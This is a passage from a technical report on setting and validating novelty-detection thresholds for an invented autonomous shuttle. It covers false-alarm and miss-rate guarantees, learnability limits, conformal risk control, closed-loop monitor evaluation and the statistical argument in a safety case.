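A hospital may run a detector over a whole archive of scans and send the flagged ones to a radiologist. If 100 of 10,000 scans are novel and the detector catches 90 of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 495 ordinary scans, so 85% of the scans the radiologist reviews are false alarms. The hospital may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

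The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by adapting the cut-off to the batch. For a target of 10%, it sorts the 10,000 p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most 0.1 × *k* ÷ 10,000, and flags the *k* scans with the smallest p-values. If *k* is 80, the cut-off is 0.08%. About 8 in 10,000 ordinary scans would have a p-value that low by chance, which is 10% of the 80 alarms. The calibration set needs at least 1,249 scans for any p-value to be that low.

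The p-values in a batch depend on each other because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores are unusually low, every new scan looks more novel. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within its target, on average over calibration sets.

Other standard methods also fail, including Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to decide whether a batch contains anything novel. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, Fisher's test with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly reports novelty in 20.5% of ordinary batches. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the error rate exceeds 71.7%. They derive a correction, but a developer using the textbook formula would not know it was needed.

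Novel inputs often cluster, as when most of the unusual scans come from one newly installed machine. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses such patterns by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger for groups, places or times where novelty seems more common. Learning the weights from the same batch would normally invalidate the guarantee, because the method would no longer treat all the scans alike.

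To restore the guarantee, Sun and colleagues pair each scan in the batch with an extra scan known to be ordinary, and give both the same weight. If the batch scan is also ordinary, each is equally likely to have the lower p-value. They therefore estimate the number of false alarms by counting the pairs in which the extra scan has the lower p-value and that value is below the cut-off. If 9 extra scans and 100 batch scans meet both conditions, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 9) ÷ 100, or 10%. Swapping the two scans in any pair must not change the weights.

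Sun and colleagues prove that the method controls the false discovery rate for finite batches. But the hospital needs 10,000 ordinary scans in addition to its calibration set. Because of the added 1, the method also cannot flag fewer than ten scans at a 10% target, so it would be of little use if only three were novel.

The false discovery rate is the wrong target for the shuttle, because the shuttle has to decide on each frame as it arrives and its risk budget allows a detector whose alarms are about 91% false. That rate of false alarms would be terrible for the hospital.

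### Misses and drift

None of these guarantees covers misses. The proof holds regardless of the quality of the scores, so a detector that gave every frame a random score would also meet the false-alarm limit. At the shuttle's limit, that detector would miss 99.9997% of novel frames. Magesh and colleagues point out that no one can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the novel inputs.

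The miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate depends on the kind of out-of-distribution data, as it did in the tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. At a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, Reehorst and Schniter's detector missed 0.7% of street-number images but 45.7% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

A threshold calibrated on ordinary data can work well if the scores separate ordinary from out-of-distribution inputs. Seo and colleagues simulated a car that had to avoid a region absent from its training data. Its safety monitor recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when they raised the threshold by 0.3. They could measure this only because they knew which states were unsafe. They say their statistical guarantee covers one component, not the safety of the whole robot.

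The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds when ordinary data change, because new inputs are then not exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose winter light raises all the invented detector's ordinary scores by 5 points, half a standard deviation. At the exact threshold of 75.4, false stops would rise from 0.1 to almost 1 an hour. The developer would have to recalibrate on winter driving data.

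## Estimating the miss rate for inputs nobody has seen

Ordinary frames are enough to guarantee the shuttle's false-alarm rate, but they contain no information about its miss rate, which depends on which novel encounters happen and how often. The developer has to show that the miss rate is at most 1%, even though some encounters will involve objects nobody has thought of.

### Two towns with the same ordinary data

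More ordinary data would not help, because two towns with identical ordinary traffic can have different miss rates. For any detector and threshold that flag some possible inputs and accept others, every novel encounter in one town could involve something that the detector flags, such as a fallen tree, which would make the miss rate 0%. Every novel encounter in the other town could involve something that it accepts, such as a person in a carnival costume, which would make the miss rate 100%.

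A developer who recorded only ordinary frames would get the same scores, threshold and false-alarm guarantee in both towns. Any miss rate estimated from those frames would also be the same, so it would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the towns.

A detector has to accept inputs that fall between its training examples, or it would raise an alarm on almost every new frame. Novel inputs can also fall between those examples, so a detector can't avoid the problem by flagging everything unlike its training data.

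### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that a better learning algorithm can't remove the difficulty in general. They consider sets of possible worlds, where each world has one distribution of ordinary inputs and one of novel inputs. Detection is learnable for such a set if there is a single algorithm, trained only on ordinary data, whose error rate in each world approaches the lowest that its type of classifier can achieve there as the data grow.

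If the set contains every possible world, detection is learnable only for trivial types of classifier, because ordinary and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose that half of the ordinary inputs look exactly like half of the novel ones, and that the rest are easy to tell apart. If 10% of all inputs are novel, the best rule accepts the ambiguous ones and errs on 5% of all inputs. If 90% are novel, the best rule flags the ambiguous ones instead, with the same error rate. An algorithm trained only on ordinary data can't distinguish these two cases, and choosing the wrong rule raises the error rate to 45%.

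The neural networks that Fang and colleagues analyse can learn detection in all worlds without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so no dataset could come close to covering them. A later extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, so a developer can't avoid the problem by ranking inputs first and choosing a threshold later.

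Detection remains possible under narrower assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible distributions of ordinary data, detection is learnable exactly when each of them has one classifier that is close to the best for every novel distribution that could accompany it. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable type of classifier, when a minimum distance separates novel inputs from ordinary ones. It may be impossible when the two are similar, as with two collections of everyday photographs that contain different classes, but they leave this case open. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

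Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the amount of data needed vary from world to world, which turns several negative results positive. Detection still can't always be learned when in-distribution and OOD inputs merely don't overlap, because infinitely many worlds fit any finite sample. It can be learned if the two are separated by a known minimum distance, using a simple detector that accepts an input only if it lies within that distance of a training input. If this assumption is true, the detector never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

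The shuttle's developer can't rely on such a distance. No amount of ordinary data can confirm it, and a person in a slightly odd coat looks much like one in a normal coat. The detector could also need too much data. If each input has 20 features, and the minimum distance is a tenth of the range of each, covering the whole range takes at least 5²⁰ training inputs, or about 95 trillion. The detector may need fewer, because real frames fill only part of that range, but nobody knows how large that part is.

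These theorems rule out a guarantee without assumptions about novel inputs, so every estimate of a miss rate needs such an assumption. A particular detector can still work well on a particular route.

### Substitutes for unseen inputs

When developers have no sample of future novel inputs, the best substitute for the shuttle is the list of hazards from its hazard analysis, which engineers can stage with dummies and props. This assumes that the detector scores staged encounters much like real ones, which the developer can check against the few real encounters on record. It also assumes that the list is complete, which nobody can check in advance.

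Ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong can substitute for novel inputs and are easier to obtain. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained three networks on CIFAR-10 to estimate their own confidence. They chose the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers on ordinary images, then used it to detect images from other collections. The average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was between 10.6% and 12.7%, compared with 9.1% to 10.9% when the threshold was tuned on the novel images themselves.

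That is a small loss for a method that needs no novel data, and the substitute threshold was on the cautious side in every test. But the method works only if the network's uncertainty is at least as high for novel inputs as for the inputs it misclassifies. This may not hold, since the digit classifier labelled a dog as a 7 with at least 98% confidence. Error rates of around 10% are also far too high for the shuttle.

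Researchers can also generate artificial outliers from the network's internal features. A common method draws them from the edges of bell curves fitted to the ordinary data. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that real anomalies may have a structure that these simple distributions don't capture. They instead create outliers by moving away from the ordinary data in directions where the data vary little, stopping where the novelty score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of ordinary scores.

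They reasonably use these outliers to train a network, but using them to estimate a miss rate would be circular, because the method sets their scores in advance. A detector with the same novelty score would catch all of them if its threshold were at the 95th percentile, and miss all of them at the shuttle's threshold, which only 1 ordinary frame in 360,000 may exceed. Neither result would help estimate how often the detector misses costumes.

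Developers can use encounters recorded during real driving instead of imitations. But if the shuttle saves video only when the detector raises an alarm, the collection contains no misses and the estimated miss rate is zero. Reviewers therefore have to search footage selected without regard to the detector's scores. At one encounter per 100 hours, they would need to review about 30,000 hours of driving to find 300 encounters. A trial fleet of ten shuttles would need nine months to record that much, and the result would apply only to similar routes and seasons.

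Some developers use no substitute. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) wanted to protect translation systems and chatbots without assuming access to novel examples, so they set the threshold to let at least 80% of ordinary texts pass. This caps the false-alarm rate at 20% but leaves the miss rate unknown. They also found that a novelty detector may remove texts the system translates well and keep texts it translates badly.

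### Does it help to tune on other threats?

Dang and colleagues tested whether a threshold tuned on a broad mixture of strange images from the internet also works on new kinds of input.

They trained or fitted four kinds of monitor to each of two networks on each of three small-image datasets, which makes 24 monitors. Two kinds of monitor use the network's internal features and two use its outputs. The researchers exposed each monitor to nine threats, one at a time:

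- three collections of images from unknown classes,
- three alterations of ordinary images, namely brightening, pixelation and blur,
- three kinds of adversarial attack.

In this study, a miss is a wrong answer from the network that the monitor accepts, and a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects. For each monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues built four tuning sets. One contained only ordinary images, including those that the network misclassified. The others added images of that threat, images of the eight other threats, or both. A separate test set always contained ordinary images and images of that threat.

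Tuning also requires a measure of success. The researchers began with F1, which combines the share of errors that the monitor catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every input in the test set. F1 doesn't include correct answers that the monitor accepts, so if 80% of a tuning set is errors, rejecting everything scores 0.89 out of 1.

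They tried two remedies. One was to balance the tuning set by repeating examples from the smaller group before calculating F1. The other was to use the g-mean:

g-mean = √((1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A monitor that rejects everything has a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its g-mean is zero. Balanced F1 generally led to fewer misses, while the g-mean led to fewer false alarms.

Tuning on ordinary images plus the actual threat worked best, as expected. Once the other eight threats were in the tuning set, adding the actual one made no significant difference, because its images were a small part of the mixture. Adding the other threats to ordinary images improved results under balanced F1 but worsened them under the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach. Tuning on ordinary images with the g-mean gave a better g-mean in the test than tuning on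 the mixture of threats with balanced F1, and the two did not differ significantly in F1. They advise developers who don't know the threat to use ordinary images and the g-mean.

This is close to what DeVries and Taylor did, because the ordinary tuning set contains the network's mistakes. The newer study therefore supports using their substitute rather than a collection of unrelated threats, although it also shows that neither works as well as knowing the real threat.

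One example from the study shows how much the tuning set can matter. The monitor measures feature distance on CIFAR-10, and the threat is an adversarial attack.

| Tuning set | Misses, g-mean | False alarms, g-mean | Misses, balanced F1 | False alarms, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 9% | 32% | 3% | 45% |
| Ordinary images and the actual threat | 12% | 29% | 9% | 32% |
| Ordinary images and other threats | 39% | 16% | 6% | 35% |

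Every row uses the same monitor, with an AUROC of 0.848. The other threats range from imperceptible attacks to very strange-looking images that the network still classifies correctly. They spread the scores of both right and wrong answers so widely that choosing the threshold by g-mean resulted in three to four times as many misses. Dang and colleagues chose this case because it showed the largest differences among monitors that separate right from wrong answers well, so it is not typical.

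### How far the result applies to a shuttle

The advice to maximise the g-mean does not suit the shuttle, because the g-mean gives the two error rates equal weight. For the invented detector from the start of the report, following it would set a threshold with more than 4,000 false alarms an hour. The shuttle's threshold has to come from its false-alarm limit, and we then need to estimate how many novel encounters the detector misses at that threshold.

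Caution is also needed because the study uses tiny, unconnected images, whereas the shuttle has video and a deadline for stopping. The study compares ranks across 216 combinations of monitor and threat, which shows that one approach tends to do better than another but not by how much. Those combinations share only six networks and nine threats, so the statistical tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

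Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on road video, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) supports its central finding that the choice of tuning data matters. The paper reports that a detector's performance can vary significantly with the novel dataset used to tune it, and proposes tuning with the training data alone. Doing so improved detectors with many adjustable parameters and made little difference to those with few.

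Computer security has a similar problem. According to *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), 12.5% of the connections in one dataset's validation period were malicious, compared with 0.6% in its test period. A threshold that suits one period may therefore not suit the other.

### How many encounters a test needs

A developer who has representative cases can use them to put an upper limit on the miss rate. Suppose the threshold is already fixed and the detector misses 1% of encounters. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent encounters is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If the detector catches all 299, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 encounters without a miss.

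A detector has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but longer:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. A developer who plans 299 encounters but would extend the test to 473 after one miss gives a detector with a 1% miss rate a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

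A test can have far fewer independent observations than trials. If engineers stage 300 encounters with ten costumes, and the detector either always catches a given costume or always misses it, they have only ten independent observations. Ten successes out of ten support only an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. Using 300 different costumes once each is better than using ten costumes 30 times each.

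If the developer applies the limit only to encounters in which the shuttle would otherwise act wrongly, and these are one in ten, the engineers have to stage about 2,990 encounters to get 299 that count.

### Conformal risk control for misses

The same encounters can also help set the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the counting method for false alarms to other kinds of loss, including misses. Applying it to misses requires a calibration set of novel encounters.

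For the shuttle, the developer would give each encounter the highest score that the detector produces early enough for the shuttle to stop. An encounter is a miss if this score does not exceed the threshold. With *n* calibration encounters and a maximum miss rate α, the developer chooses the highest threshold for which

(number of missed encounters + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 999 encounters and an α of 1%, the detector may miss up to nine of them, so the threshold goes just below the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 99 encounters, no threshold meets the condition, and the detector would have to raise an alarm every time.

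The added 1 counts the next encounter as a miss. A developer who already knew its score could choose the highest threshold that misses at most a share α of all *n* + 1 encounters. If the encounters are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being a miss under that threshold is at most α. The real rule is at least as cautious because it counts the next encounter as a miss whatever its score.

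The method also works for partial misses, such as when a program that outlines gut polyps leaves out some of a polyp's pixels. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated such a program on 1,000 images, limiting the average share of polyp pixels missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual divisions must therefore have exceeded 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

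A developer who needs confidence in one particular threshold should use more encounters. If the threshold lies just below the lowest of 99 scores, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%. With 299 scores, the chance is 5%, the same as in the test of a fixed threshold.

The method requires that lowering the threshold never turn a caught encounter into a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail almost completely without this condition. A simple threshold satisfies it, but a shuttle that ignored further alarms for ten seconds after a false one would not, because a lower threshold could trigger a false alarm just before a person appeared.

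The other condition is exchangeability, which is the main weakness when the novelty is unforeseen. Suppose the detector misses 1% of encounters of the kinds in the calibration set, but a tenth of encounters in service are of other kinds, and it misses all of those. The real miss rate is then 10.9%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable, but its guarantee weakens the more the new cases differ from the calibration data, and the size of that difference is unknown for objects nobody has seen.

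Conformal risk control is still useful for the shuttle as an early check. The false-alarm limit sets the lowest permissible threshold, and the listed encounters set the highest. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the detector fails even on the kinds of novelty its developer expected, and there is no reason to consider unexpected kinds.

### Reporting the miss rate

A report should give an upper bound on the miss rate for each listed kind of novelty and a separate allowance for unlisted kinds, because a single miss rate would not separate what the developer tested from what the developer assumed. The shares and test results in this example are invented, and each bound has 95% confidence.

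| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Test result | Upper bound on miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road | 60% | 0 of 1,000 missed | 0.30% | 0.18% |
| Person in a bulky costume | 25% | 0 of 500 missed | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Person lying on the road | 10% | 0 of 300 missed | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| Unlisted kinds | 5% | None | 100% (assumed) | 5.00% |
| Total | 100% | | | 5.4% |

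The detector passed every test, yet the total is more than five times the 1% limit. Ten times as many tests of the listed kinds would reduce it only to about 5.0%. If unlisted kinds made up 0.5% of encounters instead of 5%, the total would be about 0.95%, within the shuttle's limit. The shares of encounters therefore need to be checked as carefully as the test results. The separate limit for people needs its own table.

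The developer can use recorded drives to estimate the share of encounters that are of unlisted kinds. If 10 of 200 recorded encounters match no entry on the list, the share is about 5%. Adding those ten to the list does not bring the share to zero. The Good–Turing method (Good, 1953) estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the ten encounters were of ten different kinds, and every other kind appeared at least twice, the chance that the next encounter is of yet another kind is still about 5%. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the recorded driving, and it depends on how finely the reviewers divide encounters into kinds.

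The assumed miss rate of 100% for unlisted kinds is deliberately pessimistic, and a developer may want evidence for a lower figure. The developer could leave a whole kind out when building and tuning the detector, then test on it. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026), a study of malicious circuits hidden in chip designs, recommends such a test when the design that hosts the circuit will be new. It warns that a good result on new variants in a familiar design is no substitute, and that a lower threshold may catch more circuits in an unfamiliar design but can't improve a poor ranking.

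Suppose the shuttle's developer does this for 19 kinds in turn. If the next unlisted kind were exchangeable with those 19, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the detector does worse on it than on any of them. But somebody had thought of or already met each of the 19 kinds, and the detector's designers may have had them in mind. Kinds that nobody thought of could easily be harder to detect. A developer who assumes a miss rate below 100% for them should state the figure, the reasons for it and the total that would result if it were wrong.

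## Checking that the whole system meets the accepted risk

A detector can meet its limits for misses and false alarms while the shuttle still causes more deaths than its target allows. The alarm may come too late for the shuttle to stop in time, the shuttle may stop unsafely, or the detector may raise no alarm in the very encounters where the perception model is wrong.

### Between the alarm and the stop

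The shuttle's specification counts a late alarm as a miss, but the cutoff for "late" depends on an assumed stopping time of 1.5 seconds. If the shuttle needed 1.8 seconds to stop on a wet road, the detector would have two frames instead of five to raise an alarm for an object in view for 2 seconds, and the miss rate would rise even with the same detector.

Published detection rates often don't account for when the alarm came. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor caught 99% of a robot's failures with 3% false alarms, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. That is soon enough to call a technician but too late to prevent the failure. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulated brake commands that came on average 0.35 seconds before the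 car would have hit something. With that much warning, a shuttle that brakes at a constant rate and needs 1.5 seconds to stop would still hit a person at about 73% of its original speed.

Failed stops count toward the same accepted risk as misses. If one in 200 caught encounters ends in a failed stop, as assumed earlier, a detector that misses 0.8% of encounters meets its own 1% limit, but the combined rate of misses and failed stops is about 1.3%.

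### Tests in which the alarm changes what happens next

In an open-loop test, engineers run the detector over recorded video, so an alarm has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the alarm triggers the fallback and the next frame depends on what the shuttle did.

Some failures appear only in closed loop, where the detector's output affects its later inputs. If the shuttle stops just short of a person lying on the road, the person may be below the camera's field of view. The novelty score then falls, the alarm clears and the shuttle drives on. A recording from a bus that steered around the person contains no frames from that position, so the detector would pass a test on it.

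Closed-loop tests need a score that covers the whole system. The four researchers who argued that monitors should target model errors had already proposed one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give every situation a safety score and a score for progress with the system's task, and add up each score over everything that follows a prediction. They then compare the model alone, the model with its monitor, and an imaginary model that is always right:

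safety gain = average safety with the monitor − average safety without it

residual hazard = average safety with a perfect model − average safety with the monitor

availability cost = average progress without the monitor − average progress with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. If the inputs are separate images and all errors are equally bad, the formulas reduce to counting:

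safety gain = wrong answers with an alarm ÷ all inputs

residual hazard = wrong answers without an alarm ÷ all inputs

availability cost = right answers with an alarm ÷ all inputs

For the shuttle, the safety score can be the negative of deaths per hour. Without a detector, novel encounters would cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. With a detector that just meets both limits, misses cause 10⁻⁸ and needless stops another 10⁻⁸, so the safety gain is 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the residual hazard is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If each stop lasts two minutes, the availability cost is about 13 seconds an hour, or 0.4% of the time. The counting version would leave out deaths from needless stops because it treats false alarms as harmless.

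### A braking car and a landing drone

Guerin and colleagues scored two monitors, first by counting errors and then by what happened to the system. The first monitor stopped a simulated car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly. The researchers ran a scene in which a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars 53 times, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

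The second monitor checks landing zones for a drone that has lost its position over a city and must land. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the drone picks the safest circular zone without roads or buildings. The monitor re-examines each candidate zone at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds a forbidden pixel. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 420 images, consisting of 70 originals and five altered versions of each.

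| Test | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Share of hazard removed | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, by detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 76% | 0.065 |
| Car, by accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 0.800 |
| Drone, by candidate zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | 81% | Not computed |
| Drone, by the zone it chose | 0.108 | 0.212 | 34% | Not computed |

Both monitors look much worse when judged by results. The drone's monitor can reduce safety by rejecting a good landing zone, because the next choice may be more dangerous or there may be no other zone. Counting errors zone by zone ignores this, and in some cases the drone was less safe with the monitor than without it. Guerin and colleagues did not compute an availability cost because an emergency landing has no purpose besides safety.

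The figures are rough. Without the monitor, about 8 of the 53 car runs would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of those. Four out of eight is compatible with a true share from 16% to 84%. The 80% loss of availability is partly due to the rules, which never let a stopped car drive on. The drone test compares zones in still images and involves no flight. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), an earlier study of the same landing system, concluded that existing monitors were not yet robust enough to ensure safety, and that some did well on their own metrics but did little for the system.

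Researchers still often score images one at a time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting version to a program that finds the runway during a landing. The program was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. Three monitors together reduced the residual hazard to 10.5%, but they rejected correct answers on 31.1% of the images. With mild noise added to the images, the novelty monitor rejected 99.8% of them, which removed every error.

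Dario and colleagues consider it acceptable to reject many corrupted images because such corruption is rare. However, noise from a faulty camera could last for the whole approach, and their test does not cover what an aircraft does when it has no runway position. They concede that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

### Closed-loop results from robots and cars

Seo and colleagues came closest to a closed-loop test of this report's procedure, because they calibrated their novelty threshold on whole runs of ordinary data. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. When a safety filter predicted a failure, it replaced the arm's next movement with a safer one. The researchers compared a filter that avoided only the kinds of failure in its training data with filters that also avoided unfamiliar situations, testing each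 from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and novelty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with a cruder novelty score | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding novelty detection cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, to 20%. The cruder score, which does not separate the model's ignorance from ordinary randomness, had an 18% failure rate, but 1,000 starts are too few to distinguish that from 20%. It differed more clearly in that the arm failed to finish in 28% of attempts. Both results depend on how the arm recovers after each intervention, so a false-alarm rate would not have revealed them. The robot still failed 20% of the time with novelty detection, so calibrating the threshold did not make it safe.

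*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that predicts collisions from a driving program's internal values. Its alarm serves the same purpose as a novelty detector's, though the monitor isn't one. In 1,000 simulated runs with a dangerous object ahead, at the side or approaching head-on, braking to a standstill at the first alarm reduced collisions from 63.9% of runs to 23.7%.

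In the simulator, a simpler version of the monitor had a lower AUROC than the full version (0.78 against 0.87) but left fewer head-on collisions (43.6% against 55.6%). The comparison is uncertain because it covers only 14 scenes, but it is a good reason not to choose a vehicle's detector by AUROC.

Every simulated run was dangerous, so Xiong and colleagues could not measure the harm from needless stops in simulation. On recorded ordinary driving, with one false alarm every two minutes, the full monitor warned of only 34% to 54% of the collisions in the driving program's planned paths, depending on the program. The shuttle's limit of one false stop in ten hours is 300 times stricter. Between 11% and 21% of the planned collisions involved objects that the driving program had not detected, and at a fixed false-alarm rate the simpler monitor caught a smaller share of these than of the others.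 This is direct evidence that a monitor tends to fail when the model whose internal values it uses fails.

A monitor can also make a vehicle less useful without making it much safer. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares ways of supervising a driving program on 160 simulated routes. The program completed 63.8% of the routes alone, but only 46.3% with a monitor that slowed the car when the program was uncertain. The size of this loss is doubtful because the paper promotes a rival method and used one run per route. In the paper's own system, a check that rejected unsafe manoeuvres reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but also lowered success from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car often could only brake. Success rose above 80% only when the car could also plan a way around the obstacle.

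Engineers can test whether the alarm itself prevents the harm. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented the collision in 82. The paper notes that it did not test braking at moments without an alarm. If braking at a random moment also prevented most of the collisions, the detector would have contributed little to preventing them. The shuttle's developer should test braking both at the alarm and at random moments without one.

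### Thirty million hours without a death

The most direct evidence would be to run the shuttle and count deaths. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e to the power of −10⁻⁷ × *T*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

*T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

Ten trial shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take 750 years to complete 30 million test hours. A fleet of 1,500 would take five years, but the public would be exposed to the risk before the test had shown it to be acceptable. One death during the test would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. Even if the shuttles were twice as safe as the target, they would have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death.

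Checking only the share of the accepted risk assigned to missed novelty, 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, would take 300 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the software and the streets don't change during the test, and no operator would want that for five years.

### Evidence that takes less time

A simulator can skip the uneventful hours. If a novel encounter occurs once per 100 hours, an accepted risk of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour allows one death per million encounters. Three million simulated encounters without a death would show, at 95% confidence, that the system meets this limit, whereas the same test on the road would take 300 million hours. Fewer encounters are enough if the simulator records impact speeds and the developer converts each into a probability of death.

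Developers can also simulate the dangerous encounters more often than they happen in service, as long as they weight the results by exposure, which is how often each kind of encounter happens. If people make up a tenth of novel encounters in service but half of the simulated ones, each simulated encounter with a person counts 0.2 times and each one with an object counts 1.8 times. The result can be wrong if these frequencies are wrong or the list of encounters is incomplete. It can also be wrong if the detector scores simulated images differently from camera images, which developers can check by recreating recorded encounters in the simulator and comparing the scores.

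A second option is to count less severe events, which happen more often. Suppose bus accident records show 50 light injuries for every death. A target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour then corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ light injuries per hour, and 600,000 hours without a light injury would support that target. A fleet of 150 shuttles could drive those hours in a year. This assumes that the ratio for buses also holds for shuttles. If shuttles rarely bumped into anything but failed to brake at all for unfamiliar people, their crashes would be fewer and deadlier. With ten light injuries per death, the same 600,000 hours would support a limit no lower than 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is five times the target.

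Staged deployment starts with a few vehicles on easy routes, often with an attendant on board, and adds more as evidence accumulates. This mainly limits the harm from a mistake. If the shuttle were 100 times as dangerous as its target, ten vehicles would cause 0.4 deaths in a year on average and 1,500 would cause 60. Staged deployment proves little by itself, since a year of ten shuttles without a death supports only an upper limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, 750 times the target. It also assumes that later routes resemble the first ones, and that somebody with a commercial interest in expansion will stop it if the evidence is bad. Operators have to count each intervention by an attendant as a failure, because otherwise the record will include failures the attendants prevented as safe operation by the shuttle.

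Before launch, only simulation can estimate injury rates as low as the shuttle's target, so the estimate has to come from simulation, and the other two methods can test it. If the simulation implies 5 × 10⁻⁶ light injuries per hour, the expected number for ten shuttles in their first year is 0.2. The chance of three light injuries that year would be about 1 in 900 if the simulation were right, so if three occur, the operator should withdraw the shuttles until someone finds the error.

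### The argument from accepted risk to threshold

A reviewer at the approval authority sees none of this work directly and has to judge it from the manufacturer's safety case. According to Hodge and colleagues, developers derive safety requirements for each learned component from those for the whole system, by analysing how the component could contribute to a hazard. For the shuttle's threshold, the argument has eight steps:

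1. The whole vehicle may cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the figure in the EU footnote.
2. Missed novelty may cause a tenth of that, and the shares of all causes add up to no more than the whole.
3. Novel encounters, as the specification defines them, would cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour without a detector, so the detector may miss at most 1% of them.
4. The share for needless stops allows one every ten hours.
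5. The chosen threshold meets that limit on trips that represent a year of service.
6. At the same threshold, the detector misses at most 1% of encounters, including an allowance for unlisted kinds, and meets the separate limit for people.
7. Misses and failed stops together stay within the budget in closed-loop tests.
8. All other causes stay within their shares, and pedestrians and cyclists face no more risk than they do from buses.

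Setting the argument out in steps makes a gap easy to see. With the invented test results for the shuttle, the argument fails at step 6 because the total upper bound on the miss rate was 5.4%, so the authority could not yet approve the shuttle.

Uncertainty also accumulates, because steps 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 each depend on statistical estimates. If each holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that all five hold may be as low as 75%. To have 95% confidence in the whole argument, the developer would need 99% confidence in each of the five, which would take more data.

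### Groups whose data were scarce

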